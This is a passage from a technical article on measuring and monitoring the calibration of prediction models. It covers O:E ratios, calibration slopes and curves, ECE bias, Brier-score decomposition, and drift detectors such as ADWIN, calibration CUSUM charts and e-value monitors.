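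ADNEX shows that a model can remain useful despite a fairly large calibration error. Although it underestimated risk, its net benefit was higher than that of operating on everyone or no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%. At 10%, its advantage over operating on everyone was equivalent to sparing 13 of every 100 women advanced surgery without missing any more cancers. But the cutoff with the lowest expected loss was 6% rather than 10%, so the error was still affecting decisions.

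Calibration errors shared by two models may matter less when the aim is to choose between them. In the data analyzed in *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, poor calibration in some groups of patients reduced each model's net benefit but had little effect on the difference in net benefit between models miscalibrated in similar ways.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether an error is tolerable. Van Calster and colleagues note that a very large study can find statistically significant miscalibration that is trivial, and a small one can fail to detect miscalibration that matters. Correcting a tolerable error is also risky, since the correction may fit noise or a temporary change. But a model often informs more than one decision. If clinicians use thresholds from 5% to 40%, its probabilities need to be accurate over that whole range, and if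 they also tell patients their risk, its probabilities need to be accurate at every value a patient might hear.

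## How can calibration be measured separately from discrimination?

To check calibration, an analyst compares the model's predicted probabilities with the actual outcomes for a window of labelled cases, such as one quarter's hospital admissions. All the measures below use these probabilities and outcomes, but they detect different errors and need different numbers of cases.

### Totals, intercept and slope

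The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio, which is the number of positives divided by the sum of the predictions. A ratio below 1 means the model overpredicts. In the earlier example of falling prevalence, 500 positives occurred against 880 expected, a ratio of 0.57. Some studies report the inverse, so readers need to check which number is the numerator.

The calibration intercept measures the same error on the log-odds scale. It is the constant in a logistic regression of the outcomes with the predicted log-odds as an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. A second regression estimates that coefficient, which gives the slope. Van Calster and colleagues find the O:E ratio more intuitive than the intercept. They compute confidence intervals for all these measures by resampling the window with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating each time.

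The ratio and the intercept miss errors that cancel in the total, and the slope can miss a curve that bends away from the diagonal in one place and back in another.

### How much of a deviation is chance?

If a model is perfectly calibrated, the outcome of a case with prediction p has variance p(1−p). Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, use this to calculate how far the observed total should stray from the expected one. If outcomes are independent, the standard error of the difference is

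√(sum of p(1−p) over all cases)

Suppose 5,000 predictions add up to 500 expected events and only 425 occur. The sum of p(1−p) is largest when all the predictions are equal. It is then 5,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 450, so the standard error is at most 21.2. The shortfall of 75 is therefore at least 3.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a deviation this large in about one window in 2,500. If the predictions are as spread out as those of the earlier model with an AUC of 0.856, the standard error is 18.5 and the shortfall is 4.1 standard errors.

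In the same window, the standard error of an AUC of 0.856 is about 0.012 by the usual approximation, or 0.009 if the scores are normally distributed as in the example. The AUC would have to fall to about 0.83 to be two standard errors below its old value. If the shortfall comes from lower prevalence or better treatment, the AUC may hardly change, so a larger sample would not help detect it.

Calibration measures have a much smaller advantage over AUC in detecting a weaker relationship between score and outcome. The standard error of the calibration slope in this window is about 0.04, so a slope of 0.9 is 2.4 standard errors below 1. A real weakening of that size would also lower the AUC by about 0.025, or roughly two standard errors.

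With 500 predictions instead of 5,000, the same 15% shortfall would be only 1.1 standard errors. These figures assume a single planned check, and weekly checks require stricter limits. The true standard error is also larger when outcomes depend on each other, as infections on one ward do.

### Calibration curves

A calibration curve can reveal errors that the intercept and slope miss. The older method sorts cases into five or ten groups by predicted probability and plots one point per group. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a smoothed curve instead, because cases with very different predictions can fall in the same group and the plot changes with the group boundaries. To draw the smoothed curve, the analyst regresses the outcomes on the predictions with a flexible method such as loess, which gives the most weight to cases with similar predictions. The analyst still has to choose how many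 neighbouring cases to average over, since using more removes noise but also detail.

An isotonic curve needs no such setting. It assumes only that true risk never falls as the prediction rises. The analyst sorts the cases by prediction, merges any two neighbouring groups in which the lower predictions have the higher event rate, and gives the merged group its combined rate. The analyst repeats this until no pair is out of order. For the ten cases in the first example, the curve is at 0% for predictions up to 20%, at 50% for predictions from 30% to 60%, and at 100% for the predictions of 80% and 90%.

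Ten cases are too few to show that a prediction of 80% means certainty. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, point out that the isotonic curve gives the best score possible on its own data without changing the ranking, but overfits easily. Its assumption that risk never falls as the prediction rises can also hide a reversal. If the 15% and 40% groups in the earlier three-group example swap risks, the isotonic curve merges them at 27.5%, while a grouped plot shows the observed frequency falling from one group to the next.

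Guy and colleagues measure calibration without grouping or smoothing. They sort the cases by prediction, keep a running total of observed minus predicted outcomes, and divide it by the number of cases. The Kuiper metric is the highest value of this running total minus the lowest, counting the starting value of zero. It equals the largest net error over any unbroken range of predictions, so underprediction at low scores can't cancel overprediction at high ones. For a calibrated model, the metric averages at most about 1.6 times the standard error of the mean difference between observed and predicted outcomes. In the window above, that average is at most 0.007, while the shortfall alone makes the metric at least 0.015.

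The Kuiper metric does not give the size of the error in a typical prediction. A gap of 10 percentage points in 15% of cases and a gap of 1.5 points in all of them can both produce a Kuiper value of 0.015, although the larger gap could change many more decisions. Telling them apart still requires a curve.

### Expected calibration error and its bias

Machine learning papers usually report the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps:

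ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|

The result depends on how the bins are chosen. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most popular choice is 15 bins of equal width. Equal-width bins work badly for rare outcomes. In the earlier model with a prevalence of 10%, 72% of cases have a prediction below 10%, so with ten equal-width bins, all of these cases share one bin and their errors can cancel.

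The ECE is also biased upward in small samples, because it averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed rates, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 5,000 cases predictions close to 10%, and the cases are split into ten equal groups. The average chance gap in a group of 500 is 1.1 percentage points, so the ECE is about 1.1 points instead of 0. With only 500 cases in total, it is about 3.3 points. A clinic's ECE would therefore rise if its patient numbers fell over the summer, even if the model's calibration had not changed.

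The bias also makes real drift harder to detect. If the true event rate in the 5,000 cases is 8.5%, the ECE averages 1.6 points, compared with 1.1 for the perfect model.

Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 cases each time, and the ECE was consistently well above zero. They found that bins with equal numbers of cases give less bias than bins of equal width, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample. They recommend two corrected versions of the ECE. The first estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. The second puts equal numbers of cases in each bin and uses as many bins as possible while the observed frequencies still rise from bin to bin. When they used the usual ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers, it led to the best method for three classifiers, while the second version did so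 for seven.

Minimizing the ECE can lead to choosing the wrong model. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that, under known calibration measures, a miscalibrated predictor can have a lower expected error than one that reports the true probabilities. This is partly due to sampling noise. If all 5,000 cases get the same 10% prediction, they fall in one bin, where the gap between predicted and observed rates that arises by chance averages only 0.3 percentage points. A model that distinguishes between patients spreads them over smaller bins with larger chance gaps, so it can look worse than one that doesn't.

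### Why the Brier score and log loss are not enough

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. Both scores are strictly proper, which means only the true probabilities give the best expected score. Accuracy and the F1 score are not proper at most thresholds. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ovarian cancer model ADNEX, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got markedly worse.

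A proper score can still move in the wrong direction when the population changes. The table uses the earlier example, in which the model has an AUC of 0.856 and prevalence falls from 10% to 5%.

| Score | Before the fall | After the fall | After the fall, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.068 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Log loss | 0.236 | 0.162 | 0.149 |

The Brier score improves by 37% even though every prediction becomes too high. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, explains how this can happen. For a case with true risk q and prediction p, the expected score is q(1−q) + (p−q)². An error of 10 percentage points in the prediction adds only 0.01. If the true risk rises from 10% to 20%, the score gets worse by 0.07 even when the prediction stays perfect. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions that were 10 points too high had a median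 score of 0.064 in one population, while perfect predictions in another scored 0.168.

Hoessly therefore advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population, which isn't possible when monitoring a drifting model. Scaling the score doesn't solve the problem. The scaled Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to that of a model that predicts the event rate for everyone. In the example it drops from 0.24 to 0.10, but perfect recalibration would raise it only to 0.17. The rest of the drop, from 0.24 to 0.17, comes from the lower prevalence.

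The two scores also weight errors differently. Suppose a model predicts 0.1% when the true risk is 1%, and 50% when the true risk is 59%. The second error adds 100 times as much as the first to the Brier score, but the two add similar amounts to the log loss (0.014 for the first and 0.016 for the second). Ferrer and Ramos prefer the log loss for high-stakes uses because the Brier score gives so little weight to errors near 0 and 1.

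### Separating calibration loss from the rest

A proper score is the sum of a part caused by miscalibration and a part that recalibration can't remove. For the Brier score, let y be the outcome and c the true event rate among cases with prediction p.

1. The error p − y equals (p − c) + (c − y).
2. Its square is (p − c)² + (c − y)² + 2(p − c)(c − y).
3. Among cases with the same prediction, y averages c. The last term therefore averages zero, and (c − y)² averages c(1 − c).

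This gives

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c)

The first average is the calibration loss and the second is the refinement loss. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that all proper scoring rules split this way, and *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) gives a short general proof. For the log loss, the calibration loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true rate and the prediction.

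Replacing every p with its c removes the calibration loss and leaves the refinement loss unchanged. The calibration loss is therefore how much the best possible recalibration would lower the score. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes it this way. In the table above, it is 0.0034 for the Brier score and 0.013 for the log loss, or 8% of the total in each case.

Refinement loss depends on prevalence as well as on how well the model separates the classes, so it cannot replace the AUC. In the example, it fell from 0.068 to 0.039 because prevalence fell, while the AUC stayed at 0.856.

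In practice, nobody knows c, so the analyst has to estimate it with a calibration map, a function that turns the model's predictions into recalibrated ones. Ferrer and Ramos define calibration loss as the average score of the original predictions minus the average score of the recalibrated ones, and they recommend fitting the map on different data. With a single window, the procedure is:

1. Divide the cases at random into five parts.
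2. Fit the map on four parts, for example a logistic regression on the predicted log-odds, and use it to recalibrate the fifth.
3. Repeat until every case has a recalibrated prediction from a map that was fitted without it.
4. Subtract the average loss of the recalibrated predictions from that of the original ones.

Without the held-out step, the estimate can show miscalibration that doesn't exist. The ten cases in the first example have a Brier score of 0.1275, and an isotonic curve fitted to the same cases lowers it to 0.10. This suggests that 22% of the score is calibration loss, but most of the drop could be noise. On held-out data, a map fitted to noise makes the predictions worse, so the estimate can be negative. A small negative value means the analyst found no miscalibration that this map could repair.

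The map must also be able to correct the miscalibration it is used to measure. Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, multiplies all the log-odds by one number but can't add a constant, so it can't fully correct a change in prevalence. In a simulation with ten classes, Ferrer and Ramos found that calibration loss based on temperature scaling greatly understated the error caused by wrong class proportions. For measuring drift, the map should have at least an intercept and a slope.

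*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the average absolute error, which the ECE is meant to measure. For each held-out case, the map only has to indicate whether the prediction p is too high or too low compared with the true probability. The case contributes p − y if the map indicates too high and y − p if it indicates too low, where y is the outcome, and the estimate is the average of these contributions. A wrong indication lowers the expected result, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true error.

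They compared 17 estimators on the predictions of 176 binary classifiers, with new outcomes simulated from known probabilities. For the absolute error, most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same cases were too high in 69% to 98% of the simulated samples, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions. The most accurate estimator was a held-out version with a simple three-parameter map. The gradient-boosting map that Berta and colleagues recommend as the default tied for second with the ordinary ECE in equal-sized bins. The ECE can therefore be reasonably accurate, but it tends to be too high, which can cause a false alarm.

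Berta and colleagues also divide the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, but these terms can mislead when outcomes are rare. They call a model overconfident if it gives too high a probability to the class it predicts is more likely. A predicted risk of 30% gives the negative class a probability of 70%. If the true risk is 17%, that probability should be 83%, so the model is underconfident even though it overpredicts risk.

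### Tests and tolerances

A statistical test of calibration gives a yes-or-no answer, with a false alarm rate for each check. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, long the default in medicine, compares observed and expected events in ten groups. Van Calster and colleagues call it outdated. *Calibration* recommends against it because it has little statistical power and its p-value does not describe the kind or size of the error.

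Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, keeps the groups but tests only for a few smooth patterns of error across them. For a model checked on new patients, these are a constant error, a tilt, a bend and a double bend. Using more groups doesn't weaken the test, because the number of patterns stays the same. In a cohort of 70,000 patients, this test rejected calibration at every number of groups, whereas the Hosmer–Lemeshow result changed with the number chosen.

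Ebrahim focuses mainly on bad records. When one record in a thousand had a corrupted input, the false alarm rate of Stukel's test, an established alternative, rose from 5% to 12%, and with ten such records it reached 63%. With ten groups, the new test had about the same average power on new patients as a joint test of intercept and slope. Its false alarm rate stayed below 10% when ten records in a thousand were reversed, while the joint test's did not. This robustness matters because a false alarm caused by data entry errors could lead a hospital to change the model when it should clean the data. The hospital still needs to find the bad records, so it should monitor the inputs as well.

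With enough cases, any test will reject a model for an error too small to matter. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) recommends building the acceptable error into the hypothesis and, where errors in one direction are harmless, testing only for errors in the other. Its examples are weather forecasts and robot positions, but the idea also applies to classifiers. Suppose a hospital tolerates overprediction as long as at least 90% of the expected events occur. In the window with 500 expected events and 425 observed, the limit is 450, and the observed count is only 1.2 standard errors below it. The data are therefore only weak evidence that the error exceeds the tolerance, although they are strong evidence against perfect calibration.

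### Reading the measures together

Recent papers differ on whether to report calibration. Ferrer and Ramos argue that a proper score is enough to judge a model, and that a calibration measure is useful only to someone who can change the system. Van Calster and colleagues recommend the AUC, a smoothed calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the predictions in each outcome class. These positions are closer for a deployed model, because its owner can usually recalibrate it and needs to know what kind of repair to make. Guy and colleagues would replace the ECE with the Kuiper metric. That metric suits an automatic check, but a person looking for the cause of miscalibration still needs the calibration intercept, slope and curve, and the AUC.

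The table lists likely causes for combinations of these four, with the intercept estimated at a fixed slope of 1. For the example model and a window of 5,000 cases with about 500 events, differences of up to about 0.1 in the intercept, 0.08 in the slope and 0.02 in the AUC are within two standard errors.

| Intercept | Slope | Calibration curve | AUC | Likely kind of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
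| Not 0 | Near 1 | Entirely above or below the diagonal | Stable | Label shift, a change in baseline risk, or an input that now reads uniformly higher or lower |
| Any | Below 1 | Too flat | Stable | A software change that stretched the predictions, or a weaker relationship offset by more varied cases |
| Any | Below 1 | Too flat | Lower | Noisier or missing inputs, or a weaker relationship between inputs and outcome |
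| Any | Above 1 | Too steep | Higher | More precise inputs, or a stronger relationship |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | On the diagonal | Changed | Covariate shift that made cases more or less alike |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | Bends away from the diagonal in places | Nearly stable | A new case mix that exposes a misspecified model, or a change affecting one range of risk |
| Any | Far below 1 | Falls in places | Lower | Real concept drift that reordered the risks |
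| Near 0 | Near 1 | On the diagonal | Stable | No visible drift, though errors in subgroups may cancel |

The average prediction can help to separate the causes in the first row, as it did in the earlier comparison of nine changes.

Liberski and colleagues interpret any slope other than 1 as structural drift, but noisier measurements also lower the slope. Analysts should therefore check the inputs for errors and missing values before refitting the weights.

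### Calibration within subgroups

Opposite errors in two groups can cancel in every measure discussed so far. Suppose 5,000 patients are split equally between two clinics, and the model gives everyone a risk close to 10%. About 250 events are expected in each clinic, but one has 310 and the other has 190. The O:E ratio is 1.00 for all patients together, but 1.24 in one clinic and 0.76 in the other, and each clinic's count is four standard errors from the expected number.

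A calibration curve for all patients can miss this too. If the errors cancel at each predicted probability, the curve follows the diagonal and the calibration loss is zero. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) explains why by splitting the refinement loss further, into the information lost when the model compresses the inputs into a single score and the uncertainty that remains even with all the inputs. If the inputs identify the subgroup, errors that differ between subgroups with the same score are part of the lost information. Recalibrating the score can't remove these errors, because patients with the same score would get the same new probability.

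Van Calster and colleagues suggest separate calibration plots for important subgroups, whether or not the model uses the variables that define them. They do this for ADNEX by menopausal status. Small samples make this difficult. In a clinic with 250 patients and 25 expected events, 24% more events than expected is a difference of only 1.3 standard errors. Someone who checks dozens of small groups will also find large errors by chance.

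Guy and colleagues divide each subgroup's Kuiper metric by its standard error and report the largest result, rescaled to be comparable with the metric for the whole population. They tested the method on a model that predicts which of 134,094 Californian households own a tablet computer. After recalibration, the Kuiper metric for all households was 0.0037, below the 0.0045 expected by chance. But in the worst subgroup it was still about six standard errors, compared with an average of about 1.6 for a calibrated model.

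Dividing by the standard error is essential. In the same data, the largest unadjusted metric rose from 0.41 to 0.53 after recalibration, although calibration had improved both overall and by the adjusted subgroup measure. The unadjusted search had found very small groups with noisy results.

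## How can calibration be monitored over time without constant false alarms?

A hospital that tests its model's calibration every day at the 5% level can expect about 18 false alarms a year even if calibration never changes, because the 5% false alarm rate applies to each of the 365 tests. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps applying it to new data.

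Daily tests are also poor at detecting real drift. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients a day, each with a predicted risk of 10%, and the true risk drops to 8.5%. The expected daily total falls by 1.5 events, but its standard error is 3. Alarms would rise from about 18 a year to about 29, and nobody could tell which ones were due to the drift.

A stricter limit stops the false alarms but makes the test almost useless. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the year at 5%, each daily test must use a significance level of about 0.014%. The test would then signal only on a day with no events or at least 24. Yet over 50 days the shortfall adds up to 75 of the 500 expected events, which is 3.5 standard errors. A good monitor therefore has to accumulate evidence from day to day and set its limits to allow for the number of checks.

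Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm by an amount that depends on whether the tests share data. Valentin calculated that ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. When Ebrahim simulated ten tests on accumulating data, the chance was 21%, lower because each test reused the patients from earlier ones. Running each test at the 0.5% level reduced it to 3%, but this requires fixing the number of tests in advance.

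Many monitoring systems don't use a statistical test. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a rule that raises an alert when a measure such as accuracy or the AUC falls a set margin below its validation value. The rule has no stated false alarm rate, and its real rate depends on the number of cases. In the earlier window of 5,000 cases, an AUC of 0.856 has a standard error of about 0.012, so with a margin of 0.02, chance alone would trigger the alert in about 5% of checks. With a quarter as many cases, it would do so in about 20%. If applied to the AUC, the rule would also miss most of the calibration drift described so far.

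### Detectors that watch the error rate

Most drift detectors for data that arrive one case at a time track the model's error rate. The drift detection method (DDM), for example, signals drift when the running error rate rises about three standard deviations above its lowest level so far.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a variable-length window of recent values. It splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. According to *Driftage*, which builds a monitoring system on ADWIN, the detector drops the older part when the averages differ by more than a chosen confidence level allows. ADWIN tries many possible splits, so the user doesn't have to specify when the change happened. The values can be losses, or 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one.

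Tracking only whether predictions are right or wrong discards their probabilities. If the cutoff is 50%, a case predicted at 30% is classified as negative whether its true risk is 30% or 17%. When prevalence fell from 10% to 5% in the earlier example, every prediction became too high, but the error rate at a 50% cutoff fell from 8.8% to 5.1%, because most errors were missed positives and there were now fewer positives to miss. For right-or-wrong data, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* describes an ADWIN test of the hypothesis that performance can only have improved. That test would not signal here because the error rate fell.

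The error rate can also stay the same while calibration gets worse. If a software update turns every 75% prediction into 90% and every 25% prediction into 10%, each case stays on the same side of the cutoff and the model makes the same mistakes.

These detectors also lack a long-run guarantee on false alarms. Farran notes that DDM's limits are rules of thumb, and that ADWIN bounds the chance of a false alarm only within a single window. ADWIN makes more comparisons as the stream gets longer, so the chance of at least one false alarm keeps rising.

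### A calibration curve that moves with each case

ADWIN can watch calibration if someone gives it a measure of calibration error instead of classification errors. Davis (2019), in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, designed such a system for hospital models, and Davis and colleagues published it as an article in 2020. It works as follows:

1. When a patient's outcome becomes known, the system pairs it with the model's original prediction.
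2. It uses the pair to make a small adjustment to a calibration curve, which is a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predictions. The method is stochastic gradient descent, which moves the coefficients a little in the direction that fits the newest case better.
3. It reads off the curve's estimate of the true risk at that prediction. The distance between the estimate and the prediction is the current calibration error.
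4. It adds this error to an adaptive window and compares the older and newer errors.
5. If the newer errors are significantly larger, it signals drift and drops the older part of the window.
6. The patients who remain in the window are candidates for the data used to update the model.

A simple version of the second step shows how slowly the curve moves. Suppose the curve lies on the diagonal, the next patient has a predicted risk of 20%, and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) is 0.01. The curve's value at 20% drops to 19.9% if the patient doesn't have the event and rises to about 20.4% if the patient does. These adjustments roughly cancel when one patient in five has the event, but the curve gradually sinks below the diagonal when only one in ten does.

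A high learning rate lets the curve follow a sudden change quickly, but it also makes the curve fluctuate by chance, which can look like drift. A low rate gives a smooth curve that lags behind real changes in calibration.

The last step makes this system more useful than an alarm alone, because a team updating a model has to decide how far back its data can go without including patients from before the change. In simulations, the windows consisted mostly of cases from after the drift began. The system raises an alarm only when error grows, not when calibration improves.

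The system's false alarm rate over the whole run is unknown. The limits of ADWIN's guarantee apply to it, and the guarantee assumes independent values, but successive errors here are strongly correlated because they come from one slowly moving curve. A hospital could estimate the rate by simulating outcomes from the model's own predictions and counting the alarms.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2020 system as limited to logistic regression models. This seems to be a misunderstanding. The system uses logistic regression for the calibration curve, which requires only predictions and outcomes, and Davis designed the method to work with any learning algorithm.

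### The calibration CUSUM

Franck and colleagues adapt the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced for quality control in 1954. Their chart compares two explanations for each outcome. One is that the model's probability p is correct. The other is that the true probability is

g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ)

On the log-odds scale, this formula multiplies the predicted log-odds by γ and adds log δ. This is the same linear form as the regression for the calibration slope, with slope γ and intercept log δ. When γ and δ are both 1, g(p) equals p and the model is calibrated.

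The user chooses the size of error that would be important to detect quickly, such as doubled odds (δ = 2, γ = 1). Each outcome then adds to the evidence:

1. If the case is positive, the chart computes log(g(p)/p). If the case is negative, it computes log((1−g(p))/(1−p)). This is the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when miscalibration explains the outcome better.
2. It adds the result to a running sum.
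3. If the sum falls below zero, the chart resets it to zero.
4. If the sum exceeds the current limit, the chart signals.

Doubling the odds of a 10% prediction gives a probability of 0.2/1.1, or 18.2%. An event adds log(0.182/0.10) = 0.60 to the sum, and a non-event adds log(0.818/0.90) = −0.095. If the model is calibrated, there are nine non-events for each event. Seven are enough to cancel what one event added, so the sum keeps returning to zero. If the odds have doubled, there are only 4.5 non-events for each event, and the sum rises by about 0.17 per event.

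The reset to zero keeps a long run of calibrated cases from hiding a recent problem. Without it, each calibrated case would lower the sum by 0.026 on average, and after 1,000 such cases the sum would have to rise from about −26 before the chart could signal.

### Simulated limits

The chart's limit has to change over time because some cases carry more information than others. At each step, the program draws 5,000 sets of outcomes from the model's probabilities, as if the model were calibrated, and calculates the sum for each set. With a false alarm rate of 0.005, the limit is the value that 0.5% of the simulated sums exceed. The program discards those sums and starts the next step from the rest. The chance of a false alarm at any step is therefore 0.005 if there hasn't been one before.

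At this rate, false alarms should be 200 steps apart on average. When Franck and colleagues tested the chart on simulated predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages were between 205 and 234 steps. They attribute the difference to outcomes being discrete, so the sum can't always match the limit exactly. The waiting times varied widely, and in a tenth of the runs the first false alarm came within about 26 to 41 steps.

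The next table gives the average number of steps to a signal after real miscalibration, with each chart designed for the error it faced.

| Type of miscalibration | One case per step | Three cases per step |
|---|---|---|
| True odds are double the predicted odds | 37 | 20 |
| True odds are half the predicted odds | 38 | 19 |
| Slope of 0.5 (predictions too extreme) | 28 | 16 |
| Slope of 2 (predictions too cautious) | 43 | 18 |

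Grouping the cases in threes means that detection takes fewer steps but more cases. Detecting doubled odds takes about 59 cases instead of 37, partly because the limit allows one false alarm every 200 steps, which is now 600 cases. Users therefore have to choose the false alarm rate based on how many cases they see. At a rate of 0.005 per step, a hospital with 100 patients a day that treated each patient as a step would get a false alarm about every two days.

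The chart also takes longer to detect a change when outcomes are rare. If the odds double, a case with a predicted risk of 2% provides, on average, about a fifth as much evidence as a case from the simulation. The published delays are therefore too short for a model of rare events.

A chart designed to detect a large error can miss a smaller one. At a predicted risk of 10%, the sum for doubled odds tends to rise only when the true risk exceeds 13.7%, which corresponds to odds 43% higher than predicted. This is useful if smaller errors don't matter. But the veterans' score overpredicted by 0.23 on the log-odds scale, and the sum for halved odds would tend to rise only if the error exceeded about 0.33, so a chart designed for halved odds could have taken a long time to signal the drift.

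### New kinds of objects in a stream of images

Franck and colleagues also tried the chart on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small images of animals and vehicles. They trained a neural network on 40,000 images to tell vehicles from animals, then recalibrated its probabilities on a separate set, leaving birds and airplanes out of both sets. They then monitored its predictions on 7,500 more images. The first 3,500 showed only types of objects from the training set, and half of the rest showed birds or airplanes.

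The birds and airplanes entered at image 3,501, and the chart signaled at image 3,533, after the network had processed about 16 bird and airplane images. In a second run, the network's training and recalibration data included birds and airplanes, and the chart never signaled.

The network had to be recalibrated before monitoring because a CUSUM detects departures from perfect calibration, so it can't warn of new drift in a model that was already badly calibrated. The network was trained on all ten types of objects and had a calibration slope of only 0.17 before recalibration, which means its probabilities were far too extreme. The chart's sum for these raw probabilities rose quickly from the start in both runs.

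In the image test, Franck and colleagues used a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per step. They estimated the alarm limit from 100,000 simulated sums, so it rests on about one simulated value per step and is probably noisy. The change in the test was also sudden and large, and they expect a longer detection delay if new kinds of objects appear only occasionally.

Whether an alarm was raised also depended on the chart. Of four charts run on the same images, the two designed to detect doubled odds and a slope of 0.5 signaled, while the two for halved odds and a slope of 2 did not. A team that doesn't know what kind of error to expect can run all four, but this can raise the false alarm rate up to four times. Setting each chart's false alarm rate to a quarter of the intended total keeps the combined rate from exceeding that total.

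The limits also distinguish this chart from the Page–Hinkley test, a popular drift detector that uses the same kind of running sum. Franck and colleagues note that the drift detection literature rarely discusses how much the monitored values vary. In Farran's experiments, Page–Hinkley with its software's default settings raised a false alarm in 99.6% of streams.

### E-values and Ville's inequality

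A CUSUM controls how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one. Monitors based on e-values can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Here the hypothesis is that the model is calibrated. You can think of an e-value as the payout of a $1 bet against the model. If the model is calibrated, the bet doesn't make money on average. If the bettor starts with $1 and puts the whole payout into the next bet each time, the money at any point is the product of the e-values so far.

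By Ville's inequality, from 1939, the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α if the model is calibrated. For α = 5%, the threshold is $20. To see why, suppose each bettor stops on reaching $20. The average amount of money can't exceed the original $1, and if more than 5% of bettors reached $20, their money alone would push the average above $1. A monitor that checks after every case and signals at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

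Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, apply this to forecasts. They imagine a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test at that point isn't valid, because the forecaster chose the sample size after seeing the data. Waiting may not help, because an opposite bias in the second half of the year could cancel the first and hide both. With e-values, the forecaster can watch the results as they arrive and reject the model as soon as the evidence reaches the limit.

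For a binary classifier, the likelihood ratio from the CUSUM is already an e-value. At a predicted risk of 10%, a $1 bet that the odds have doubled returns $1.82 for an event and $0.91 for a non-event. If the risk is 10%, the average return is 0.1 × 1.82 + 0.9 × 0.91, which is $1. If the odds have doubled, the money grows by about 3% per case and takes about 98 cases to reach $20.

The guarantee makes late drift harder to detect. After 1,000 calibrated cases, a bettor who never stops has almost nothing left and would need about 940 further cases with doubled odds to reach $20. One solution is to divide the original $1 among many bettors who start at different times. Farran gives the bettor who starts at case t a share of 1/(t(t+1)), and these shares add up to 1. The bettor who starts at case 1,001 has only about a millionth of a dollar but has lost none of it, and needs about 550 cases to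 reach $20. This is still slower than a CUSUM at its usual settings, because the chance of a false alarm has to stay below 5% for as long as the monitor runs.

Part of this delay is avoidable. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) notes that the real chance of crossing the limit is often much lower than Ville's inequality allows. It proposes lower limits that keep the guarantee without changing the bets.

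The product of e-values can also lose its guarantee when outcomes are slow to arrive. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that simply multiplying the e-values keeps the guarantee if each outcome is known before the next forecast, but generally fails for longer horizons. A different stopping rule or a modified product can restore the guarantee, though the modified product has much less power. A hospital that predicts death within 30 days could have the same problem if the outcomes of patients treated at the same time depend on each other.

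### PITMonitor

Farran's PITMonitor uses e-values to test a different hypothesis, that the model's calibration has stayed the same. It should not raise an alarm for a model that has always overpredicted by the same amount, but it may raise one if calibration improves.

The method is designed for models that predict a whole distribution for a numerical outcome, such as tomorrow's temperature. For each case, it calculates the probability integral transform (PIT), the share of the predicted distribution that lies below the actual outcome. If the actual temperature is at the 80th percentile of the forecast, the PIT is 0.8. For a calibrated model, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean the forecasts are too narrow.

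The monitor then takes four steps:

1. It ranks the newest PIT among all those so far and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1, with a small random adjustment. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
2. It keeps a histogram of the earlier ranks, with 100 bins in Farran's tests, and bets that the next rank will fall where earlier ones have concentrated. If a bin holds 2% of the total instead of 1%, a rank in that bin pays $2.
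3. It combines the bettors with different starting times into one total.
4. It signals when the total reaches $20.

After an alarm, it also estimates when the change occurred by finding the starting point after which the ranks look least evenly spread.

Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before the drift and 2,500 after. The predictions came from a neural network trained on a regression problem. The competing detectors monitored the network's errors and used their default settings. The delays in the table are measured in cases and averaged over only the streams in which the detector signaled after the drift began.

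| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, sudden drift | Delay, gradual drift | Delay, local drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
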